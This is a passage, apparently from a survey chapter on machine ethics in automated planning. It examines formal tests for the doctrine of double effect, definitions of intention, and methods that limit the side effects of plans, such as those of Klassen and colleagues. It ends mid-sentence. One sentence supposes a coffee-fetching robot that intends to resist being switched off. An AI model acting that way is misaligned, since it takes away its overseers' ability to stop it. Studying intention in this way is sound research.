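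They call this definition "far from perfect", and it fails when the good and bad effects involve the same thing. For example, it would count the needle mark on a patient's arm as a means to that patient's pain relief, because a model without the patient has no one whose pain can be relieved.

### A sum without a baseline

Their formula for net utility has a different problem. It gives each fluent *f* a utility μ(*f*, *y*) at each moment *y*. An action at time *t* passes if

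Σ (Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for fluents the action starts − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for fluents it ends) > γ,

where the outer sum runs over every moment *y* from *t* + 1 to a horizon *H*.

When the agent diverts the trolley, the two people on track 1 stay alive. The action neither starts nor ends their deaths, so saving them adds nothing to the sum. If the action counts as starting the third person's death, the sum is −1 for every moment up to the horizon. If only the movement of the switch counts, the sum is 0. Neither sum exceeds 0.5, so the formula, read literally, forbids the action that the simulation permits.

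The sum needs a baseline, and the obvious one is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The checker would add up the utilities of everything true at each moment if the agent acts, then subtract the same total for the case where it does nothing. Suppose the horizon is 10, and the trolley moves one position per moment and kills on arrival.

| | Deaths begin at moment | Total up to moment 10 | Gain over doing nothing |
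|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 and 5 | −13 | |
| Divert | 6 | −5 | 8 |
| Push | 3 | −8 | 5 |

Both actions now pass, which is consistent with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's report that the cases differ only in the condition on means. They simulated each case with and without the action, so their program may have made this comparison even though the formula doesn't include it.

The horizon has to extend past the last harm. With a horizon of 5, diverting the trolley would seem to harm no one, because the third person dies at moment 6.

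### Means as preconditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketched how to apply the doctrine to a STRIPS planner. They treat the explicit goal given to the planner as the agent's intention. If actions are also ranked from forbidden to obligatory, the planner needs only a test for whether one effect is a means to another. They propose that effect *e*₁ is a means to effect *e*₂ if *e*₁ is a precondition of some action *a*₁, *e*₂ is on the add list of some action *a*₂, and *a*₁ comes before *a*₂ in the plan.

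A program can look this up quickly, but the test also counts preconditions that have nothing to do with the goal. Suppose the hospital robot's goal is medicine-in-ward, and its noisy entrance wakes the patient, which the modeller has marked as bad.

| Step | Action | Relevant precondition | Relevant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter-ward | robot-in-corridor | patient-awake |
| 2 | greet-patient | patient-awake | patient-greeted |
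| 3 | unload | carrying-medicine | medicine-in-ward |

Greeting the patient comes before unloading and requires the patient to be awake. The test therefore counts waking the patient as a means to delivering the medicine, although the robot could deliver it without the greeting. Lindner and colleagues make a similar objection, pointing out that different actions can serve different parts of a goal and that several actions together can be a cause.

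The test also finds no means in a plan with only one action. In the footbridge task, the only action is the push. No earlier action requires the man to be dead on the track, so his death doesn't count as a means, even though the doctrine is best known for forbidding this case. The same gap affects the last step of longer plans. If unload required the patient to be awake and no earlier action did, the test would again find no means.

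A checker could fix part of this by tracing the plan backwards from the goal. It would start with the action that achieves the goal, find the earlier actions that supplied its preconditions, and repeat the process for those actions. It would then ignore the greeting and count a precondition of unload as a means. It would still miss the footbridge case, because the push saves the five by preventing an event, and no action depends on the man's death. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) summarises a rule by Fiona Berreby and others that applies to causes in general and forbids an action whose bad effect leads to a good one.

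### Deleting an effect and running the plan again

Lindner and colleagues use a counterfactual test to decide whether one fact is a means to another. If the final state of a plan π contains a goal fact *e*, another fact *m* is a means to *e* when deleting *m* from the effects of some subset of the plan's actions and rerunning the plan leaves *e* false at the end. The actions stay in the plan and keep all their other effects. Under the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, π is permissible exactly when no bad fact in its final state is a means to any goal fact.

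In the footbridge case, the checker deletes man=deadOnTrack from the effects of the push. The man then stays on the bridge, the event kills the five and the goal fails, so his death was a means. In the switch case, the man's death is not an effect of pulling the lever, because a later event kills him. The checker therefore has nothing to delete, the five survive and the plan passes. The plan with the greeting also passes, because when patient-awake is deleted, the robot skips the greeting and still delivers the medicine.

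One example shows why the checker has to try every subset. A plan switches on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. Each action illuminates the room, so the object stays visible if that effect is deleted from only one of them. The checker can detect that the goal depends on the illumination only by deleting the effect from both.

Deleting the effect everywhere isn't always right either. In the other example, pressing a button triggers an event that toggles a light and releases the button. Suppose the light is on at the start, the goal is for it to be on at the end, and the plan presses the button twice. If the checker deletes both presses, the light stays on. If it deletes one, the light ends up off, so the pressing counts as a means. (That verdict is debatable, since the light would have been on if nobody had touched the button.)

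The subsets cover only one bad fact at a time, so the checker can miss harm used as a means. In a constructed example, two big men stand on the footbridge, either of whom would stop the trolley, and the plan pushes both. If the checker deletes one man's death, the other man still stops the trolley, so neither death counts as a means. The principle therefore permits pushing two men, even though it forbids pushing one. To catch this, a checker would have to delete several bad facts together.

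### The full definition

Lindner and colleagues call a plan permissible under the principle of double effect if it meets all of these conditions:

1. No action in the plan has a negative value.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
4. The plan satisfies do-no-instrumental-harm.
5. The total value of the final state is greater than zero.

Pulling the lever meets all the conditions. Pushing the man fails to meet them because the act has a value of −1 and because his death is a means.

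Requiring a positive total is a weak form of the traditional demand that the good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad ones. If there were four people on the side track, with a combined value of −4 when dead, the total after pulling would be 5 − 4 = 1 and the plan would pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's γ lets a modeller require a wider margin.

The formal condition on means is also stricter than most people's ethics about surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that surgeons rightly amputate limbs to save lives. If an infection will spread and kill the patient unless the limb is removed, deleting the loss of the limb from the operation's effects makes the goal fail, so the loss is a means. The loss is also a bad fact that is true at the end, so the principle forbids the operation.

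Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a double-effect model for a smart home in which no negative consequence may be a means to any positive one. Lindner and colleagues test only whether a harm is a means to the goal. Suppose a horn wakes a patient, who can then enjoy a visit that the robot knew nothing about. Only Dennis's condition counts the waking as a means. Lindner and colleagues' condition seems closer to the idea of intention, but it has a loophole, because the value of the visit still counts towards the total and may be what makes it positive.

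Deciding whether a given plan satisfies the principle is co-NP-complete, as it is for do-no-harm. Four of the conditions can be checked in polynomial time, so the hardness comes entirely from the test for means. The hardness proof adapts the one for do-no-harm, deleting effects where that proof left out actions. It also gives the goal a value of 2, which keeps the total positive, so whether the plan satisfies the principle depends only on the condition on means.

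In practice, this check may often take much less computation than the do-no-harm check. Deleting a fact changes only the actions that have it among their effects. If two actions in a 22-step plan could switch off a patient's oxygen pump, the checker needs four runs for that fact, while the do-no-harm check may need millions.

Lindner and colleagues show that a plan can pass do-no-harm but fail do-no-instrumental-harm, even though the latter forbids only some harms. Their example is abstract, but a hospital version might involve a medicine cabinet that unlocks at noon if two valves are in the same position. One of the valves supplies oxygen, and it will close at noon whatever anyone does. The robot closes both valves before noon, and the cabinet unlocks.

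| What happens before noon | Cabinet | Oxygen valve at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The robot closes both valves | Unlocked | Closed |
| The same action, without its effect on the oxygen valve | Locked | Closed |
| The robot does nothing | Unlocked | Closed |

The plan passes do-no-harm because the oxygen valve ends up closed in any case. It fails do-no-instrumental-harm because, given that the robot closes the other valve, the cabinet unlocks only if the oxygen valve is closed too. The deletion test compares the plan with closing only one valve, which the robot could not have done. The robot could have reached its goal by doing nothing, so it is hard to see how the harm was a means to that goal.

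### The problem of closeness

Critics of double effect have long asked how to separate a harm from what the agent needs. The agent on the footbridge could say that the plan requires only a heavy body on the track, and that the man's death is a regrettable side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has clearly resolved it.

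In a planning model, whether harm counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how the modeller divides up the facts. Lindner and colleagues use a single fact, man=deadOnTrack, for the man's position and his death. The following constructed example replaces this fact with two variables, *place* (bridge or track) and *life* (alive or dead). The push sets place=track and life=dead, and the event kills the five if place=bridge. Being dead has a value of −1, being alive 1, and both places 0.

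| Effect deleted from the push | The man | The five | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On the track, dead | Alive | Reached |
| life=dead | On the track, alive | Alive | Reached |
| place=track | On the bridge, dead | Dead | Missed |

The plan uses the man's position as a means, and that position has a value of 0. His death has a negative value but is only a side effect, so the plan satisfies do-no-instrumental-harm. Its total value is still −1 + 5 = 4. Only the condition on the actions themselves still forbids the push, because the modeller gave pushing a value of −1. If the bystander instead presses a button that opens a trapdoor under the man, and the modeller sees nothing wrong with pressing buttons, double effect permits the plan.

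The same thing happens with temporary harm. If the robot briefly unplugs the pump to charge itself, the permanent fact patient-lacked-oxygen records the harm but doesn't help show whether it was a means. Deleting that fact leaves the socket free, so the robot still charges, and the check doesn't count the patient's lack of oxygen as a means.

A modeller's moral views can influence the choice of facts. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Similarly, a modeller who already thinks the push is wrong may find it natural to write deadOnTrack as one fact, and the checker's output would then reflect that earlier judgement.

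One remedy is to give place=track a negative value, on the ground that putting someone in front of a trolley is bad in itself. This works, but the modeller has to anticipate every such fact. A more general remedy follows the philosopher Warren Quinn, who asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to achieve a purpose through that involvement. A checker could delete all of an action's effects on a person at once. If it deletes both effects of the push, the man stays on the bridge and the five die, so he was used, however the modeller divides the facts.

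Quinn's version covers more than most people want to forbid. It includes surgery, because the surgeon involves the patient in the treatment, and would include shoving a soldier onto a grenade to protect others. Quinn therefore requires a greater benefit to justify such harm rather than ruling it out. In a planner, that could mean a higher threshold for the total when someone's involvement is a means.

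Removing a person from the model, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do, also avoids the problem of closeness on the footbridge. The two methods give different answers about self-defence, Aquinas's original case. Suppose an officer shoots an attacker who is about to kill four people. If the checker deletes the effects of the shot, the attacker kills the four, so his death is a means. If the checker removes the attacker from the model, the four are safe, so his death is not a means. Removal tests whether the agent needs the person to be there, as an agent who uses a person as a tool does. An agent who stops a threat would be better off if the person were absent.

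### The loop and the doctrine of triple effect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a variant of the switch case in which the side track loops back to the main track ahead of the five people. Diverting the trolley saves the five only because the trolley hits a man on the loop and stops. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible here than in the ordinary switch case.

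The deletion test may miss the difference when an event causes the harm. Suppose a modeller encodes the loop by adding a second event to the switch task that kills the five at time 3 if the trolley is on the left track and the man is still alive. The man's death at time 2 is an effect of an event, but the definition deletes only the effects of the plan's actions. There is again nothing to delete, so pulling the lever passes the test. If the checker also deletes the effects of events, the man survives and the trolley comes round and kills the five, so his death counts as a means. A modeller who uses exogenous events should therefore extend the test to them.

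The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for cases of this kind, where many philosophers accept an action even though harm seems to serve as a means. She distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about an effect from acting *because* it will occur. The bystander turns the trolley to get it away from the five. The bystander would have no reason to turn it if the man weren't there to stop it from coming back, but that doesn't mean the bystander aims to hit him.

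Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it, and say that their version of double effect subsumes it. That is right in the sense that any action that meets all their conditions also meets the weaker set without the condition on means. But in their own simulation, pushing the person onto the track violated only the condition on means, so a triple-effect checker that used only the other conditions would permit the push. Kamm's distinction requires a richer account of intention than deriving it from an obligation to save two people, as their program does.

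### The intentions behind a policy

An MDP or POMDP normally has a reward function where a classical task has a goal, so there is nothing to stand in for the intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord briefly sketch two changes to a POMDP. The first is to use factored states and to define the reward of a state as the sum

reward(*s*) = Σ μ(*sᵢ* = *v*),

where the sum covers each state variable *sᵢ* and its value *v* in that state. The second is to name one or more goal states that the agent seeks while it collects reward. These goal states then represent its intention. The sketch doesn't define when an effect is a means under a policy.

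They want explicit goals because, in their view, an agent's utilities alone don't show what it intends. Winning a million dollars has a high utility, but most people know they can't bring it about, so they don't intend to win it. What an agent intends therefore also depends on its estimate of its chances.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do derive intention from utilities, but they add the agent's beliefs and the alternatives it had. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that thing. Let *a* be the action, REF(*a*) a set of alternatives for comparison, and EU the agent's expected utility. The agent intends to affect the variables in *O* if *O* is part of some set *O′* such that

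EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed at the values *a* would give it),

where the maximum is over the alternatives *a′* in REF(*a*), and no smaller set inside *O′* also satisfies the inequality.

With the trolley values given earlier, pulling the lever has a utility of 4, and the alternative is to do nothing. If the survival of the five were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 5 + 1 = 6, which is more than 4, so the bystander intends to affect whether they live. If only the man's death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth −1 − 5 = −6, which is less than 4. A set containing both facts is not minimal, because the survival of the five is enough by itself, so the man's death is unintended.

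On the footbridge, fixing man=deadOnTrack saves the five even if nobody pushes. Doing nothing is then worth −1 + 5 = 4, the same as pushing, so the agent intends to affect what happens to the man. The problem of closeness returns when the modeller records his position and death separately. If only his death is fixed, he stays on the bridge and the five still die. The agent therefore intends to affect his position but not whether he lives.

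Larger sets of variables are necessary because an agent can have several reasons to act. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and either death alone would be reason enough. If one death were already guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so only both deaths together explain his action. Intending to affect a variable is also distinct from intending a particular outcome. A surgeon who removes part of a lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

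The choice of alternatives can change which effects count as intended. For example, a man might take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. Whoever applies the definition has to justify the choice of alternative, just as they have to justify the baseline for net utility.

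*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

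The definition also covers intermediate steps. If a robot has to fetch coffee and someone may try to switch it off first, the robot intends to resist, because it would skip that step if the result were guaranteed. A planner's goal would not include this intention.

Their full version adds the circumstances in which the agent causes the outcome. A spy signals submarines to head towards minefields, but some signals don't arrive, and a submarine then picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. Ward and colleagues say their version corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which implies that agents can intend outcomes they don't believe they can influence. They also give a behavioural definition, based on how an agent adapts to changes in its environment. It agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utility if the agent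 is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Many practical planners only approximate the best policy, so the behavioural definition could give the wrong answer for them.

Under these definitions, two agents with the same utilities, beliefs and alternatives would have the same intentions, which seems to contradict Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of the two cars. The disagreement is partly about the word "utility", which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use for how good or bad an outcome is and the later papers use for what the agent prefers. A car that likes killing dogs would have a different utility function in the later sense. A designer who wants to test a policy for double effect should therefore keep the reward that the agent maximises, which helps to identify what the agent intends, separate from the moral values of the outcomes, which determine whether what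 it intends is bad.

Ward and colleagues restrict their formal definition to a single decision. They note that this covers choosing a whole policy in an MDP, but leave models with several decisions to future work. With this definition, an inspector could ask what an agent intends by adopting a policy, but not what it intends by one step.

No one appears to have completed a double-effect test for POMDPs, and the 2021 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues doesn't develop the earlier sketch. To extend the deletion test, one would change the transition function so that the agent's actions no longer cause the harm, then compare the probability of reaching the goal before and after the change. Suppose a robot reaches the ward in time with probability 0.95 if it shoves a patient aside, and 0.90 with the patient's injury deleted from the model. Someone would have to decide whether that difference of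 0.05 makes the injury a means. Deleting the injury may also change what the robot observes. If the patient no longer cries out, the robot may form a different belief and take another route, so it would be unclear whether the injury or the cry made the difference.

### Does intention affect what an agent may do?

Some philosophers reject the basis of all these tests. T. M. Scanlon argued in 2008 that an agent's intentions usually don't determine whether an act is permissible, although they can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs. Frugé reports in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (2019) that many people find this link between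 permissibility and intention absurd.

The objection applies directly to plans. Suppose the bystander at the switch hates the man on the side track, so that the goal is man=dead rather than men=alive. The action and all its consequences are the same. Lindner and colleagues' definition now forbids pulling the lever, because the goal contains a bad fact and no good one. Scanlon or Thomson could reply that the bystander's wrong motive is no reason to let the five die.

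Defenders can answer that the doctrine is meant primarily to guide agents deciding how to pursue a good end, rather than to judge acts afterwards. This fits planning fairly well, since a planner uses the goal to choose its actions. Intentions also help predict what a system will do next. The car with a preference for killing dogs behaves acceptably when its only alternative is to hit a person, but on an empty road it may seek out a dog to kill. Someone deciding whether to approve the car needs to know this, even if Scanlon is right about individual acts.

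Another reply is to judge a plan by an intention the agent could have had, rather than the actual one. A plan would be permissible if it satisfies double effect under some acceptable goal. The hostile bystander may then pull the lever, because the same plan would be acceptable with the goal men=alive. Pushing the man remains impermissible in the original encoding, because any acceptable goal has to include the survival of the five, which is the only good fact in the final state, and the man's death is a means to it.

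Such a checker would need the plan and the model but not the system's intentions. It would only have to test each good fact in the final state as a goal by itself, because adding goal facts can only add ends that a harm might be a means to. It would also approve the car that likes killing dogs whenever a better-intentioned car would have hit the dog too.

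## Limiting changes the goal does not mention

The checks described so far work only if someone has marked a fact or an action as bad. If the modeller assigned no value to an open fire door, a plan that leaves it open passes them all. A designer can still limit such changes by giving the planner an incentive to leave things as they were, including things nobody thought about.

Klassen and colleagues recommend limiting changes the goal does not mention when that goal may leave out something people want. They count the fluents a plan changes, the goals it prevents other agents from achieving, or the plans it prevents those agents from carrying out.

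### Counting changed fluents

In a STRIPS task, a *fluent side effect* occurs when a fluent outside the goal has a different value at the end of the plan than at the start. A *fluent-preserving* plan reaches the goal with as few of these side effects as possible. Unlike a restore constraint, this approach doesn't require anyone to specify which facts to protect.

Closing the door from inside the ward reduces the hospital robot's four side effects to three. If the robot could also return to the corridor and shut the door from there, the only side effect left would be that it no longer carries the medicine, which happens in every plan that delivers the medicine. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, a 2021 version of the work, Klassen and McIlraith call such changes necessary and the avoidable ones discretionary.

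The main example is a robot truck that drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon live there and can't enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, but its goal is only to reach the factory.

In the 2022 experiments, an ordinary planner's plan changed 17 fluents and a fluent-preserving plan changed 13. Both plans cut the animals off from all three destinations. Cleaning a cell lowers the number of changed fluents by the same amount wherever the cell is, so minimizing that number does not favor cells that an animal needs to cross.

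### The compilation for three fluents

An ordinary cost-minimising planner can find a fluent-preserving plan if the modeller first rewrites the task. Klassen and colleagues do this by adapting a method that Keyder and Geffner published in 2009 for soft goals. Once the agent reaches its goal, an action called *end* stops it from changing anything else. The plan must then account for every fluent outside the goal, at a cost of 0 if the fluent has its initial value and 1 if it doesn't.

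For example, a robot's task might have the fluents delivered, door-closed and patient-asleep. The last two are true at the start, and the goal is to make delivered true. The robot can deliver the medicine, which leaves the door open, and it can shut the door.

| Action in the rewritten task | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliver | not ended | adds delivered, deletes door-closed | 0 |
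| shut-door | not ended | adds door-closed | 0 |
| end | delivered | adds ended | 0 |
| door-unchanged | ended, door-closed | adds noted-door | 0 |
| door-changed | ended, not door-closed | adds noted-door | 1 |
| sleep-unchanged | ended, patient-asleep | adds noted-sleep | 0 |
| sleep-changed | ended, not patient-asleep | adds noted-sleep | 1 |

The new goal is ended, noted-door and noted-sleep. The fluent delivered has no check because the original goal asks for it to change. If the robot only delivers the medicine, the rewritten plan runs as follows:

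1. deliver, at cost 0, which opens the door.
2. end, at cost 0, which is possible because the medicine has arrived.
3. door-changed, at cost 1, because the door is open.
4. sleep-unchanged, at cost 0, because the patient is still asleep.

The total is 1. If the robot shuts the door before *end*, step 3 becomes door-unchanged and the total is 0, so the planner returns deliver followed by shut-door. Shutting the door later can't reduce the total, because neither of the robot's own actions is possible after *end*. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues use this in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* to prove that the rewritten plans with the lowest total correspond exactly to the fluent-preserving ones.

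The planner could carry out the checks in any order, and there are 3,628,800 possible orders for ten fluents, so Klassen and colleagues fix one order in advance.

### The price of tidying up

The robot's own actions have no cost in this version, so the planner would add a hundred steps to avoid changing one fluent. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary action costs and adds a penalty ω for each changed fluent. In its example, a truck can deliver two packages by two equally short plans. One leaves the truck away from its starting point and changes six fluents, while the other brings it back and changes four. With any positive ω, the planner chooses the second. In the hospital task, if each action has a cost of 1, the robot shuts the door only when ω is greater than 1.

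Checking everything at the end gives the search little guidance, so Pozanco and colleagues also offer an "eager" version. It immediately penalizes each action for every fluent the action moves away from its initial value. This can count the same fluent twice. In their worked example, it gives 5 when the true number of changes is 3.

The eager version also removes the incentive to undo side effects. In the hospital task, the deliver action incurs the penalty for the open door immediately. Shutting the door afterward adds another action without removing the penalty, so the lowest-cost plan leaves the door open. A designer who wants the robot to clean up after itself needs the version that checks at the end.

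That version still does not count temporary changes, so Klassen and McIlraith define another measure that adds up the distance from the initial state after every action. This measure favours a shopper who shuts the front door on leaving over one who shuts it only on returning home. They left computing plans with this measure to future work.

### One fluent for a vase, or ten

The number of changed fluents depends on how the modeller describes the world. Suppose a robot can clear its path either by moving a chair from the left of a room to the right or by driving over a vase. Moving the chair changes two fluents, because chair-left becomes false and chair-right becomes true.

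| How the model records the vase | Changes if the vase breaks | Changes if the chair moves | Fluent-preserving choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 2 | Break the vase |
| One fluent, vase-intact | 1 | 2 | Break the vase |
| Ten fluents, one for each piece being in place | 10 | 2 | Move the chair |

All three models may be adequate for the task they were built for. But a modeller who represents the vase as ten pieces so that a repair robot can glue it together also changes how every other robot treats it. Similarly, if a SAS+ task records the chair's position as one variable and the planner counts changed variables, the middle row becomes a tie.

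Weighting the changes can correct the count, and Klassen and colleagues allow a broken vase to matter more than other changes. But somebody then has to anticipate that the vase might break, and counting was meant to make that unnecessary.

### Goals that other agents can no longer reach

Whether a change is bad often depends on what it prevents people from doing. A nurse who wants to put flowers in the vase can't if it is broken, however many fluents the model uses to describe the vase.

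Klassen and colleagues use this idea to pick out changes that are likely to be unwelcome. Suppose agent *i* can reach a goal *Ĝ* from the initial state with its own actions. A plan π has a *goal side effect* on that agent if *i* can no longer reach *Ĝ* from the state π leaves behind. The designer supplies a list *H* of pairs, each made up of a possible goal and the agent who might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight *w*. The score of a plan is

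GSE(π) = Σ *w*(*Ĝ*, *i*), over the pairs in *H* whose goal agent *i* can no longer reach after π.

A *goal-preserving* plan has the lowest possible score. If the weights are the probabilities that a given agent acts next with a given goal, such a plan minimises the chance of blocking the next agent. The weights can also represent importance, so that people keep options they are unlikely to use. A hospital might give a high weight to a patient's route to the fire exit even though fires are rare.

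With weights of 1, the truck's direct route scores 3. If the truck cleans three particular cells, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, and the score falls to 1. The truck would have to clean four cells to leave all three destinations open.

Some MDP approaches, covered in the next section, preserve only the agent's own ability to do things later. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put an item on a high shelf without limiting itself, even though shorter agents can no longer reach it.

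### Plans that no longer work

After the truck carries out the plan just described, the raccoon can reach the fountain only by a different route from its usual one. If it doesn't know about the oil, it may take the usual route and fail. A *policy side effect* occurs when a policy that would have taken an agent to its goal before the plan no longer does so afterwards. A plan's score is again a weighted sum, and a *policy-preserving* plan is one with the lowest score.

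| The truck's plan | Goals blocked | Policies broken |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the factory | 3 | 3 |
| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a detour | 1 | 2 |
| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach both the tree and the wood | 1 | 1 |

A plan that blocks a goal also breaks every policy for reaching it, but a plan can break policies without blocking any goal.

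The 2021 version required other agents' plans to work exactly as written, which can be too strict. For example, a nurse may plan to open a cupboard, take a blanket and carry it to a patient. If the robot has already left the cupboard open, she can't open it, so her plan formally fails. The 2022 version turns each plan into a policy that starts from the latest action from which the rest of the plan still works. The nurse would start by taking the blanket, and the open cupboard would no longer make her plan fail.

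The compilation for policies resembles the one for fluents. Before the search, a program works backwards through each plan to find the conditions under which its last action, its last two actions and so on would reach the goal. After *end*, the planner can approve a policy without penalty if any of these conditions is true. Otherwise, it incurs a penalty equal to the policy's weight.

### Letting the other agents try

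To find out whether a goal is still reachable by any route at all, the planner has to search for a plan on the other agent's behalf. The goal-preserving compilation builds this into the truck's own planning task:

1. The truck drives to the factory, cleaning cells on the way.
2. An action called *clone* copies the value of every fluent and ends the truck's turn.
3. An action called *reset* gives the beaver its turn. The planner moves the beaver to the tree and records that goal as reached, at cost 0.
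4. Another *reset* restores all the fluents from the copy, which puts the beaver back where it was. There is no clean route to the wood, so the planner records that goal as missed, at cost 1.
5. A final *reset* restores the fluents again and gives the raccoon its turn. The planner finds a way to the fountain, at cost 0.

The total cost is 1, which equals the score. The planner may record a goal as missed without proving that it is unreachable, but the lowest-cost plan does this only when necessary, because reaching the goal would add no cost.

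Restoring the state between attempts keeps one animal's moves from helping or hindering the next animal. The 2021 compilation got the same result by keeping a separate copy of the world for each goal. For a task with 30 fluents and three goals, the 2021 version needs 120 fluents and the 2022 version needs 60, apart from a few for bookkeeping.

This test is lenient on the truck because the planner chooses the animals' moves knowing exactly where the oil is. A goal therefore counts as achievable even if the only remaining route is very long or hard to find.

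### The 2022 experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the three compilations on the wildlife problem and on adaptations of three domains from the International Planning Competition. In Zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers; in Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on a painted one; and in Storage, hoists move crates into depots. The aircraft, robots and hoists are the agents that can hinder each other.

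All the planners were configurations of Fast Downward. One, LM-Cut, solved most tasks, but it can't handle the conditional effects that *clone* and *reset* need, so another, LAMA, solved the goal-preserving ones. The planning times below come from a desktop computer in 2022 and exclude the time needed to rewrite the tasks.

| Problem | Goals blocked: ordinary plan | Goals blocked: fluent-preserving | Goals blocked: goal-preserving | Seconds: ordinary plan | Seconds: fluent-preserving | Seconds: goal-preserving |
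|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Floortile-a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 56.4 |
| Floortile-c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 97.2 |
| Storage-c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| Zeno-c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 12.3 | 26.3 |

In Floortile-a, the fluent-preserving plan changed two fluents instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. This can happen when, for example, a single painted tile seals off a passage, while several other changes would obstruct no one. In Storage-c, by contrast, minimising change unblocked both goals without any information about the other hoists' goals.

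Policy-preserving plans were usually quicker to find than goal-preserving ones. The planner took 6.5 seconds on the wildlife problem and reduced the number of broken policies from three to one. In Storage-c, it found no plan that broke fewer policies than the ordinary plan, which broke three.

This is weak evidence of how much the method helps in general. Two of the twelve problems are copies of Storage-c with irrelevant objects added. The ordinary plan blocked a goal in only three of the ten distinct problems, so the goal-preserving planner had nothing to improve in the other seven.

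The copies show that the program scales badly. Tripling the number of objects in Storage-c raised the rewriting time from 0.9 to about 50 seconds, and the planning time for fluent-preserving plans from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds. Like the constraint compiler TCORE, the program writes out a separate action for every combination of objects. Klassen and colleagues suggest rewriting the general action descriptions instead.

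### What the list of goals leaves out

Klassen and colleagues wrote the list *H* by hand for their experiments, but Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that programs could learn such lists from data. Choosing the list raises some of the same problems as choosing the fluents. For example, if the list contains "put roses in the vase", "put tulips in the vase" and "put lilies in the vase", breaking the vase blocks three goals instead of one.

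The list also has to leave some goals out, because a robot told to preserve everyone's options would have a reason to leave the medicine cabinet unlocked for a thief. The method protects only what people can do, so it doesn't account for how they feel. Waking a patient may block none of the listed goals, so the robot could wake the whole ward without affecting its score.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge several limits that come from the order of events in their model, in which the robot finishes its plan and then one agent pursues one goal. They compare this to roommates who cook one after another in a shared kitchen. One limit is that the score doesn't cover sequences of later goals. For example, if the robot uses all but one of the clean dressings, no single goal is blocked, because any nurse can still dress a wound, but two nurses can't both do it.

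The score also does not cover agents that act at the same time. A robot that blocks a corridor for ten minutes and then moves away leaves every goal reachable, but a nurse may have needed to get past during that time. Researchers often handle such conflicts with social laws, which are rules that restrict what each agent may do so that the agents don't obstruct one another. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (2025) is recent work on this approach. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) addresses agents that do separate tasks while reducing the harmful side effects of their joint actions.

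Klassen and colleagues also warn that protecting the listed goals can leave everyone else worse off. A robot might rearrange a room to keep three listed goals reachable and, in doing so, block a fourth that nobody wrote down. They add that someone could deliberately misuse the same techniques to find plans that achieve a goal while restricting what other people can do afterwards. A related method, Stackelberg planning, already looks for the lowest-cost actions that make another agent's task as costly as possible.

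### Changing what people know or believe

A plan can leave every object where it was needed and still cause trouble if it leaves people with false beliefs about where things are. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in an agent's knowledge or beliefs that the objective does not specify.

A change the goal does not mention can create a false belief, as when someone eats the cake in the fridge and you still expect to have it after dinner. It can also create ignorance, as when a robot moves tools to an unknown place. A true belief can also do harm. In one example, Bob stays at home during a pandemic because he thinks the mall is closed. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open, and he goes there and gets infected.

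Their method builds on Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, who add other agents' expected future reward to the robot's own. In the 2023 version, the robot sees everything and acts first. A human who sees only part of the state acts afterwards. When the robot finishes, its last reward is

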